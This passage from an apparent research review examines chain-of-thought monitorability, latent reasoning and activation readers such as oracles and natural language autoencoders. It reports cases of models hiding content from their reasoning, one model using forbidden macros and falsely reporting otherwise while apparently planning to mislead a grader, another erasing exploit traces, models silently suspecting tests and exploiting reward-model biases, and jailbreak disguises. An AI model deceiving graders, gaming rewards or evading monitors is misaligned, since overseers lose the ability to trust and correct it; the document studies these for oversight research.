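The first step requires the game to allow a perfect classifier as a verifier. But a verifier that can always recognise the right answer doesn't need an explanation. Suppose it checks only the last line against an answer key, and the translator writes only "Answer: 168". The translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound, so by the theorem this is an equilibrium, even though the solution contains no reasoning. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a readable solution. In practice, any pressure towards clear working has to come from the verifier's inability to solve the problems alone. Training might also never reach an equilibrium, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge for their own version of the game.

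#### Did the solutions become easier to check?

Kim and Lee did not test legibility with people. They report that translations generally became shorter and more structured over eight rounds of training, and they print examples for the library problem. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3, adds 42 and gets 168. The translator's final version calculates 126 for today and then states "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final version contains the same two steps and ends with 126. Someone checking either version would have to notice that the addition is missing and do it themselves, whereas the solver's original text included it.

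This is only one example, but it shows that a shorter solution isn't necessarily easier to check. The solver's text was already quite readable, unlike the unintelligible solutions from Kirchner and colleagues' longest training runs, so the experiment doesn't show that a translator can make sense of reasoning that people can't follow. The verifier was also much closer in size to the translator than the verifier was to the prover in the earlier study's successful runs, and in that study a verifier as large as the prover did not make solutions clearer.

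The reward is also a concern when the solver is wrong, as it is on about 43 percent of the test set. Kim and Lee compare four translations of each solution. If the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that is more convincing than average gets a penalty equal to its standardised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 for four samples. A translation that is less convincing than average gets a penalty of 2. Training therefore favours a wrong solution that looks slightly better than average over one that looks doubtful, although the doubtful one would serve readers better. The verifier is trained to catch such solutions, but it is unknown whether people would catch them.

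#### Was the comparison fair?

The single model had to write its checkable solution straight away, while the solver could write up to 2,048 tokens of working before the translator started. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the single model's low accuracy. A fairer baseline would let one model write private working and then a clean solution.

There are other reasons to doubt the 22.3 percent figure. Training for legibility reduced accuracy by about three fifths relative to the correctness-only model in this experiment, compared with about a quarter in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and a modified reward, and they stopped training the single model after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. The result therefore shows that a translator can preserve a solver's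 accuracy, but not that a single model must lose 35 points.

#### An explanation of the answer, or of how the model found it

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than the usual meaning, that an explanation describes what produced the output. They prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer. If a solver had memorized the answer 168 from its training data, the translator could still write a correct derivation, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the solver had derived it.

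This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether 168 is right, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it. It does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model can be trusted on the next problem, or why it took an action for which there is no proof. That person needs the original working to be available and informative. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe legibility as a way to check a solution while ignoring how the model reached it.

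### How informative is the reasoning of leading models?

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. They can judge this from its actions and outputs as well as its reasoning, though the reader is often another language model. Monitorability differs from legibility. A polished proof that leaves out a guess is legible, but in that respect it is less monitorable than a rambling chain of thought that mentions the guess, even if the mathematics in the chain of thought is hard to check.

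Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning in human language gives people an unusual opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that this opportunity may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

Early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors did far better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. The underlying study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, even in the largest models of the time.

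The same study describes a choice between two equally capable models, a larger one that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller one is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to run, so the trade-off is between readability and computing power rather than accuracy. Weight-sparse networks involve the same trade-off, though the extra computing power they need is probably far greater.

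#### Work that no longer has to be written down

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. In a standard transformer, activations pass upwards through a fixed number of layers, and each position in the text can use activations from earlier positions only if they come from lower layers. Only a written word can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so a calculation with more sequential steps than the model has layers must pass through the text. The model can do shorter calculations in its activations, and may then get the right answer whatever it writes.

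Researchers estimate how much fits into this side channel by asking models to answer without written working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not measurements of how long the models took.

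Better text prediction seems to be one reason language models depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity before later training, meaning they predict the next word better, can do more without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Topic models that predicted text better also tended to have topics that made less sense to people, but the mechanism is different. In language models, better prediction makes the model depend less on its words without making them harder to understand.

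If a model can already work out an answer without writing, it can write its solution entirely for the reader and lose no accuracy. The legibility tax on grade-school problems could then disappear for strong models. But the solution would no longer need to reflect how the model got the answer, so it would be less informative about the model's own reasoning.

#### Control over what the text contains

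A chain of thought is also less informative if the model can easily leave things out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to do this on request. By November, OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control.

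This is compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. The earlier study measured how well monitors did, while the later one measured an ability that could make their work harder, and a model can have that ability without using it. OpenAI describes both control and the ability to work without written reasoning as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

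AISI also concludes, in its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the report, that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to ifeng Tech, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

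Developers report similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra, which ifeng Tech also describes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that requires long reasoning. This is consistent with the limit on how many steps a model can take without writing them down, but that limit is rising, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

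#### Training the reasoning to be informative

Developers could train models to write more informative reasoning, but rewarding text for how it looks can make it less honest. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on the chain of thought might lower a model's accuracy and also lead it to hide its intentions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in an issue brief that rewarding good reasoning steps might still be the right approach, even if it makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

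Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that needs neither labels nor a monitor during training. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output y, this is the average of

log₂ [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]

If an answer has a probability of 0.25 given only the problem, and the reasoning raises this to 1, the reasoning provides 2 bits of information about the answer. If the probability stays at 0.25, the reasoning provides none.

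Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tried the method on three models that had become less monitorable because of earlier training, such as training to shorten their reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three, which suggests that developers can reverse at least some of the decline. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not become less monitorable.

But high mutual information doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Reasoning that consists only of "the answer is 168" fully determines the final answer but doesn't help a reader check it. And if a model always answers 168, the mutual information between its reasoning and its final answer is zero however good the explanation is, because the answer is certain before anyone reads the reasoning. The measure can still reward informative reasoning when a model's responses vary, but applying it to final answers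 is of little use for problems that the model can reliably solve without writing out its reasoning.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Developers could also let models reason without words. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reduces its activations to one token at each step and then continues from that token. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits. A model that passes such vectors back to itself could keep far more detail between steps, including several possible continuations at once, though it might not use all that capacity.

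Written reasoning is informative because a long calculation has to pass through words, and latent reasoning removes that requirement. A milder change is to run activations through the same layers several times before the model writes its next word. These "looped" models still write text, but they can do more computation between words. OpenAI's lifecycle study found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written working.

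It is unclear how far leading developers have gone in this direction. The news outlet The Information reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and might have made its reasoning less transparent. According to Mills, OpenAI disputes the report and denies that Astra's reasoning has moved into a hidden layer.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), based partly on interviews with 25 experts, found disagreement over whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. If it does, AISI expects one of the strongest current sources of oversight to disappear. There would be no written reasoning to make legible, and a translator like Kim and Lee's would have to work from activations instead of text.

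## Separate models that put activations into words

Researchers have built translators that take in a model's activations and write English. Each translator is a second language model, usually a copy of the one under inspection. The inspected model runs exactly as before, so adding this separate inspection head doesn't reduce its accuracy. The English may be wrong, however, and this is hard to check because nobody has a correct translation to compare it with.

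### Answering questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a placeholder for each activation. After the copy's second layer, the software adds an activation v from the inspected model to the copy's own activations h at each placeholder:

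h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the software adds a fifth of v.

Training raises the probability of the right answer on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about hidden instructions, such as what tone the assistant takes when its instructions tell it to talk like a pirate.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
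- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations.

During training, the oracle's answers are checked against known answers, but these all concern text that the researchers already had. To test whether the oracle could report something absent from the text, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B from earlier work, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. It named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a larger model followed a coded instruction that it had been trained not to reveal, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. Methods that use no activations, such as making the model continue the sentence "The secret is", did better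 than the oracle on one of three kinds of secret.

The oracle gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because its training never rewarded it for expressing doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that its answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that it confidently made things up when pressed for details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles built on the model Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything. When they asked one about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), its answers were right half the time, no better than guessing. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83, so the oracle had picked up information that its answers didn't show.

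Asking repeatedly helps identify answers that are likely to be right. On secret words, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, it was right 94.3 percent of the time, but only 19.4 percent of cases remained. The filter removed nearly all the wrong answers, but also about three fifths of the correct ones.

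### Passing the answer through a list of concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) placed a bottleneck inside the model that reads activations. Their encoder scores each activation on 32,768 learned concepts and passes on only the 16 highest scores. The decoder, a lightly fine-tuned copy of the inspected model, answers questions from those scores alone. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. A language model has described each concept, as with sparse autoencoders, so a person can check which ones were active.

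For training, Huang and colleagues cut web text into stretches of 16 tokens. The inspected model reads two stretches, the encoder receives the activations from the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the third stretch, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts)

The aim is to predict the model's behaviour, but in this stage the decoder learns to predict the text that comes next on the web page. Training it to match the model's own predictions worked slightly worse. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about the model's assumptions about a user, such as whether the user is married.

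They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. They disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50 percent of the time. Every other method, including asking the model itself, stayed below 30 percent. For another disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate. Making the concepts readable therefore reduced the decoder's accuracy, but not the inspected model's.

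The concepts can help people check a surprising answer. The inspected model, Llama-3.1-8B, often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues prompted the decoder for the non-numerical concepts involved, its output mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Earlier work found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, so this explanation has causal support.

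Another example is less convincing. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder attributed the refusal to fear of legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, an active concept seemed to confirm this. But that concept's description covers full stops and references to future events as well as legal contexts, so it might be active on many harmless prompts too. The decoder also receives 16 graded scores for each token, which could leak information as in ordinary concept bottlenecks.

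### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Oracles need questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this with a pair of models. This work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average of

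‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a good rebuild. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.3, this fraction is 0.7. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

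This loss doesn't reward readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the rebuilt activations kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from this starting point, but its writing still got steadily worse during training.

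The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the rebuilt activation only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

#### What the descriptions contributed to audits of Claude

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

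In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491, but Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing features supported this. A more worrying case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which used macros despite an instruction not to and added a line of code stating that it had used none. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the work, although its written output never mentioned a grader.

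*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports later uses of descriptions generated from activations. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used the descriptions to find more cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader without mentioning one. When an early Mythos Preview removed the traces of an exploit it had written, this appeared in the descriptions as an attempt to avoid detection.

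Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned testing. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those, no response mentioned a suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate of flagged responses or left it unchanged.

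These rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't show how often the model believes it is being tested. With 50 descriptions per response, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand descriptions would flag about 5 percent of responses. The method can also miss real suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly stated its suspicion in more responses than the method flagged, because the randomly chosen tokens usually fell elsewhere in the response.

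In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model's developers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then taught it to secretly exploit those biases. With the autoencoder, the agent could identify the model's motive without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But an agent that could search only the early training text often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder then added nothing. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

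#### Editing a description to change the model

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuilt an activation from the original description and again from an edited one, and took the difference Δ. They then added this direction to the model's real activation:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

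The number α sets the strength of the change. In the first test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Replacing the rabbit with a mouse in the description, and changing related words to match, made "mouse" and "house" the most common rhymes. The change worked only about half the time, and some lines came out odd.

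That edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. The second test avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to work through Claude's public interface.

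Both tests support the reconstructor more than the verbaliser. They show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions with roughly the expected effect, but it might do the same with words that described the original activation incorrectly.

#### False statements

Descriptions often contain verifiably false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of these errors substantial and found that it stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. False claims were usually related to the real subject, which makes them harder to notice.

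True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim reduces the accuracy of the rebuilt activation more, on average, than deleting a false one. Neither sign is reliable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm anything important by other means.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims in an autoencoder for the smaller model Qwen3-8B by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the autoencoder's descriptions became vague. For an announcement by a Korean language programme, the ordinary autoencoder falsely mentioned a connection to two universities, while the one trained with the reward described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Using the reward only briefly at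 the end of training reduced false claims without making the descriptions much vaguer.

They also found that longer training can make the descriptions less useful. The descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written, or which technique the model had used on a maths problem, even as the rebuilt activations kept improving. These details probably contributed little to rebuilding the activation, so the verbaliser replaced them with others that contributed more.

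Compute also limits the method. Describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Why a good rebuild does not fix the meaning

Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding. Every rebuilt activation would be the same as before, but a person would read the opposite of what the description meant to the two models. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this for any reversible relabelling σ of the descriptions. If AV is the verbaliser and ∘ means "applied after", then

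(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

As in the earlier proof for output heads, the change and its inverse cancel out, so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly.

Denamganaï takes the idea from emergent communication, which studies how artificial agents invent signals in games. Agents that train only with each other can settle on conventions that nobody else understands. The initial training on English summaries makes a complete swap unlikely, and the editing test suggests that the reconstructor used "reward" in roughly its ordinary sense. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions explained 68 percent of the variance, almost as much as the 70 percent a standard one explained. Judges found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6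 percent for the standard one.

A description can also be wrong and still help the reconstructor, even without a private code. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue on these grounds that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

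Denamganaï tested this difference on the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using 96 and 93 real conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and eight rivals that changed one or two details, such as "copyright" for "trademark". A judge then ranked the accounts using only the autoencoder's description. Because true accounts can be easier to spot even without evidence, Denamganaï subtracted the score that judges got with descriptions of unrelated conversations:

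gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.60, a score of 0.65 is a gain of 12.5 percent and a perfect score is a gain of 100 percent.

For Qwen, automatic readers gained 58 to 74 percent when they only had to tell which conversation an account belonged to. When a language model read the descriptions and had to choose between the true account and its close rivals, it gained 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. It gained 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself, but only 19 percent when it read an Activation Oracle's answers instead of the descriptions. The oracle, however, received one general request and never saw the rival accounts.

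A private code wasn't the main cause of the failure, at least for Qwen, since a reconstructor trained with a different verbaliser did no worse at telling the accounts apart. Some of the failure may occur because a description of one activation can't cover every detail of a conversation. An auditor could settle these details by reading the conversation.

Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation. Running the model again without the hint gave the correct label. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges could recover little about it from any of the readers' text. Bazzani and Mossing also failed to improve their autoencoder on a similar question, and suggested that activations may contain little information about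 what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result makes this explanation less likely, at least for the two models Denamganaï studied.

### Concepts that an oracle learns not to name

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's own activations can make it worse at reading that model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each version's activations. The table gives the percentage of tests in which an oracle recovered the hidden word, for models that gave clues and were fine-tuned only on this word-hiding game.

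| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 94 | 99 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

An oracle's blind spot depended on the model it was trained on. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and every oracle was worse at reading those models.

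The information still reached the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the hidden word far more often than chance, but the later layers gave the word a low rank. Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore it. The oracles had all started from the original Qwen, so they hadn't inherited the tendency to avoid saying the word. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in every training example but was almost never part of the right answer.

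An auditor can reduce this risk by training the reader on an earlier version of the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took autoencoders trained on original models and applied them unchanged to versions that hid the secret word. It reports that the autoencoders named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. But there may be no clean earlier version if the model acquired an unwanted habit early in training.

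Autoencoders could have a similar blind spot in theory. The reconstructor can learn to add anything that is the same in every activation, so the reconstruction doesn't improve when the verbaliser mentions it. A goal that affected all of a model's activations equally could therefore be absent from every description.

### Reading or guessing

A reader built from the inspected model has the same general knowledge and tends to make the same associations. If a user mentions a grandmother in Minsk, the reader may infer that the user speaks Russian, whether or not the inspected model made that inference. The reader's answer would seem to report the inspected model's inference, but it would be the reader's own guess from the text.

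Activations usually reveal much of the text that produced them, and oracles are trained partly to predict nearby tokens. An oracle may therefore recover the text and answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a test for this. One model reconstructs the input text from the activations, and a second model answers the question from that reconstruction alone. If the second model does as well as the activation reader, the reader's success is not evidence that it reported anything beyond the text.

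Autoencoders are also open to text inversion. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version on 12 neighbouring activations at once. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64 percent of the variance, compared with about 80 percent for this autoencoder, so an autoencoder can get most of a good score by repeating what the model has just read.

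A reader model's associations can even override the activation it is describing. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier evidence of this in readers without special training. For instance, such a reader might describe a banana as yellow even if the activation represented a blue one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their verbaliser has less opportunity to guess, since it receives only a single activation, with no question that hints at the answer. But they acknowledge that it could still infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In their audit of the model with the secret motive, some descriptions named the invented study even for general prompts. The name could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights, because they built the autoencoder from that model, which had already been trained on the invented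 documents. Either source would help an auditor discover what the model had learned, but only the activation would show that the model was representing the study at that moment.

A stronger test uses facts that are neither in the text nor in the oracle's training data. Karvonen and colleagues taught models the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. Its accuracy was about 14 percent for the open models, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35 percent. Oracles can therefore extract some information that they couldn't have guessed, but far less than the models had learned, since the open models correctly answered over 80 percent of direct questions about the same facts.

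Bazzani and Mossing found a smaller advantage on ordinary writing. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's native language or age group, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than both from the text alone, so an auditor with these questions could skip the activations and give the text to a stronger model.

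## Should alignment favor a separate inspection head or one shared representation?

Activation oracles and autoencoders read models that already exist. Developers who are still designing a model can decide whether the part people read also produces the answer. They have roughly four designs to choose from.

| Design | Route to the answer | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Readable bottleneck | input → code c → answer | the code c |
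| Two heads trained together | input → activations h → answer | a report r(h), whose training also changes h |
| Reader added later | input → activations h → answer | a report r(h), whose training leaves h alone |
| Readable twin | input → activations h → answer | the code of a second model, tied to h by a bridge |

Concept bottlenecks follow the first design. A bird classifier that learns to name attributes as a side task follows the second. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles follow the third, and the weight-sparse networks with bridges to a dense model follow the fourth.

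### What each design guarantees

Suppose a company's payment system represents whether an invoice matches an order and whether an auditor will review the payment. It pays if the invoice matches or if nobody will review the payment. A separate inspection head outputs only whether the invoice matches, and it is always correct. Given two false invoices, only one of which will be reviewed, the head outputs "no match" for both, but the system pays the one that won't be reviewed.

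A bottleneck containing only the first fact would prevent this. The answer is then f(c), so for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

if c(x₁) = c(x₂), then f(c(x₁)) = f(c(x₂))

and the system has to treat both false invoices alike. Whatever else the encoder noticed, nothing outside c can affect the payment. With a side reader, the report is r(h) and the answer is f(h). Equal reports guarantee equal answers only if r(h) contains everything that f uses. Otherwise, whatever h holds beyond r(h) can still drive the answer.

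This guarantee covers the numbers in c, but not their names or the encoder that produces them. Concept scores can leak information that their names don't describe. A bone-spur score might respond to a hospital's printed marker instead of a spur, and c would look the same. The guarantee also requires people to inspect all of c. Liu and colleagues' butterfly classifier computed its answers from the same representation used to select the examples, but people saw only the examples, which are a partial report like any other r(h).

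Adding a reader to a finished model guarantees that every answer stays the same. Training two heads together guarantees neither this nor a complete report, although it may make some information easier to find. A twin's guarantee depends on how well the bridge translates. Suppose the bridge rebuilds the activations h as ĥ, and the working model's output head is a weighted sum with weights w. Then

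|w·h − w·ĥ| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h − ĥ‖

If the weights have length 3 and the bridge's error has length 0.1, the error can change the score by at most 0.3. This bound applies only to inputs for which someone has measured the error. If many layers separate h from the answer, they can also amplify a small error into a large one.

### What an inspection loss does to a shared body

When two heads share a body, developers can train everything on

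L = L_task + μ·L_inspect

This is the earlier mixture of two losses with μ = (1−λ)/λ, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to μ = 1. The gradient of a loss shows how fast it rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. For the weights of the shared body, the gradient is

g = g_task + μ·g_inspect

A step of size η changes the task loss by about

−η · (‖g_task‖² + μ · g_task·g_inspect)

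The inspection term speeds up learning of the task if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, and the two goals conflict if it is negative. Take a body with two weights, where g_task = (1, 0) and g_inspect = (−2, 1), so the dot product is −2. If the inspection term has weight μ = 0.25, the task loss falls half as fast as it would without that term. With μ = 0.5 it stops falling, and with μ = 1 it rises. Training settles where g_task = −μ·g_inspect, which isn't the best point for the task unless the inspection gradient is also zero there.

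Developers can also stop the gradient at h. The inspection head still learns from its own loss, but μ is 0 for the body, which learns only from the task. The inspection loss therefore can't reduce task performance, and it doesn't train the body to make its reports look good. But it also can't make the body more readable, so the reader has to work with whatever representation the task produces, even if that representation spreads one fact over a thousand directions.

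A stopped gradient doesn't remove all pressure, because developers also choose which models to keep. Suppose 10 of every 100 training runs produce a model with a dangerous habit, and a reader flags 8 of those 10 and none of the others. Developers who discard the flagged models keep 90 good ones and 2 bad ones. The share of bad models falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, but the same reader can't detect the two that remain. To find them, the developers need a reader that played no part in the selection.

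### The case for a shared representation

The best-known argument against explaining a model afterwards is that the explanation may not be faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if an explanation matched a model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and people can't be sure which cases those are.

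Even an explanation that always matches a model's predictions can be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving jail, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could predict the first one's outputs fairly well from race. This would wrongly suggest that the first model predicts a person's arrest because they are black. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a program used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

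*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's. For example, one program adds the numbers from 1 to 4 and gets 1, 3, 6 and 10. Another multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result to get 10. Each is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but the second program's steps wouldn't help someone repair the first.

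A shared representation can also fail if its parts are labeled incorrectly, which Gauderis and colleagues warn may happen when nobody checks what the parts do. They propose restructuring a finished model into simpler parts that compute the same function, which would make the working model itself more readable without reducing its accuracy. How well this would work on a large model depends on whether the model has such parts.

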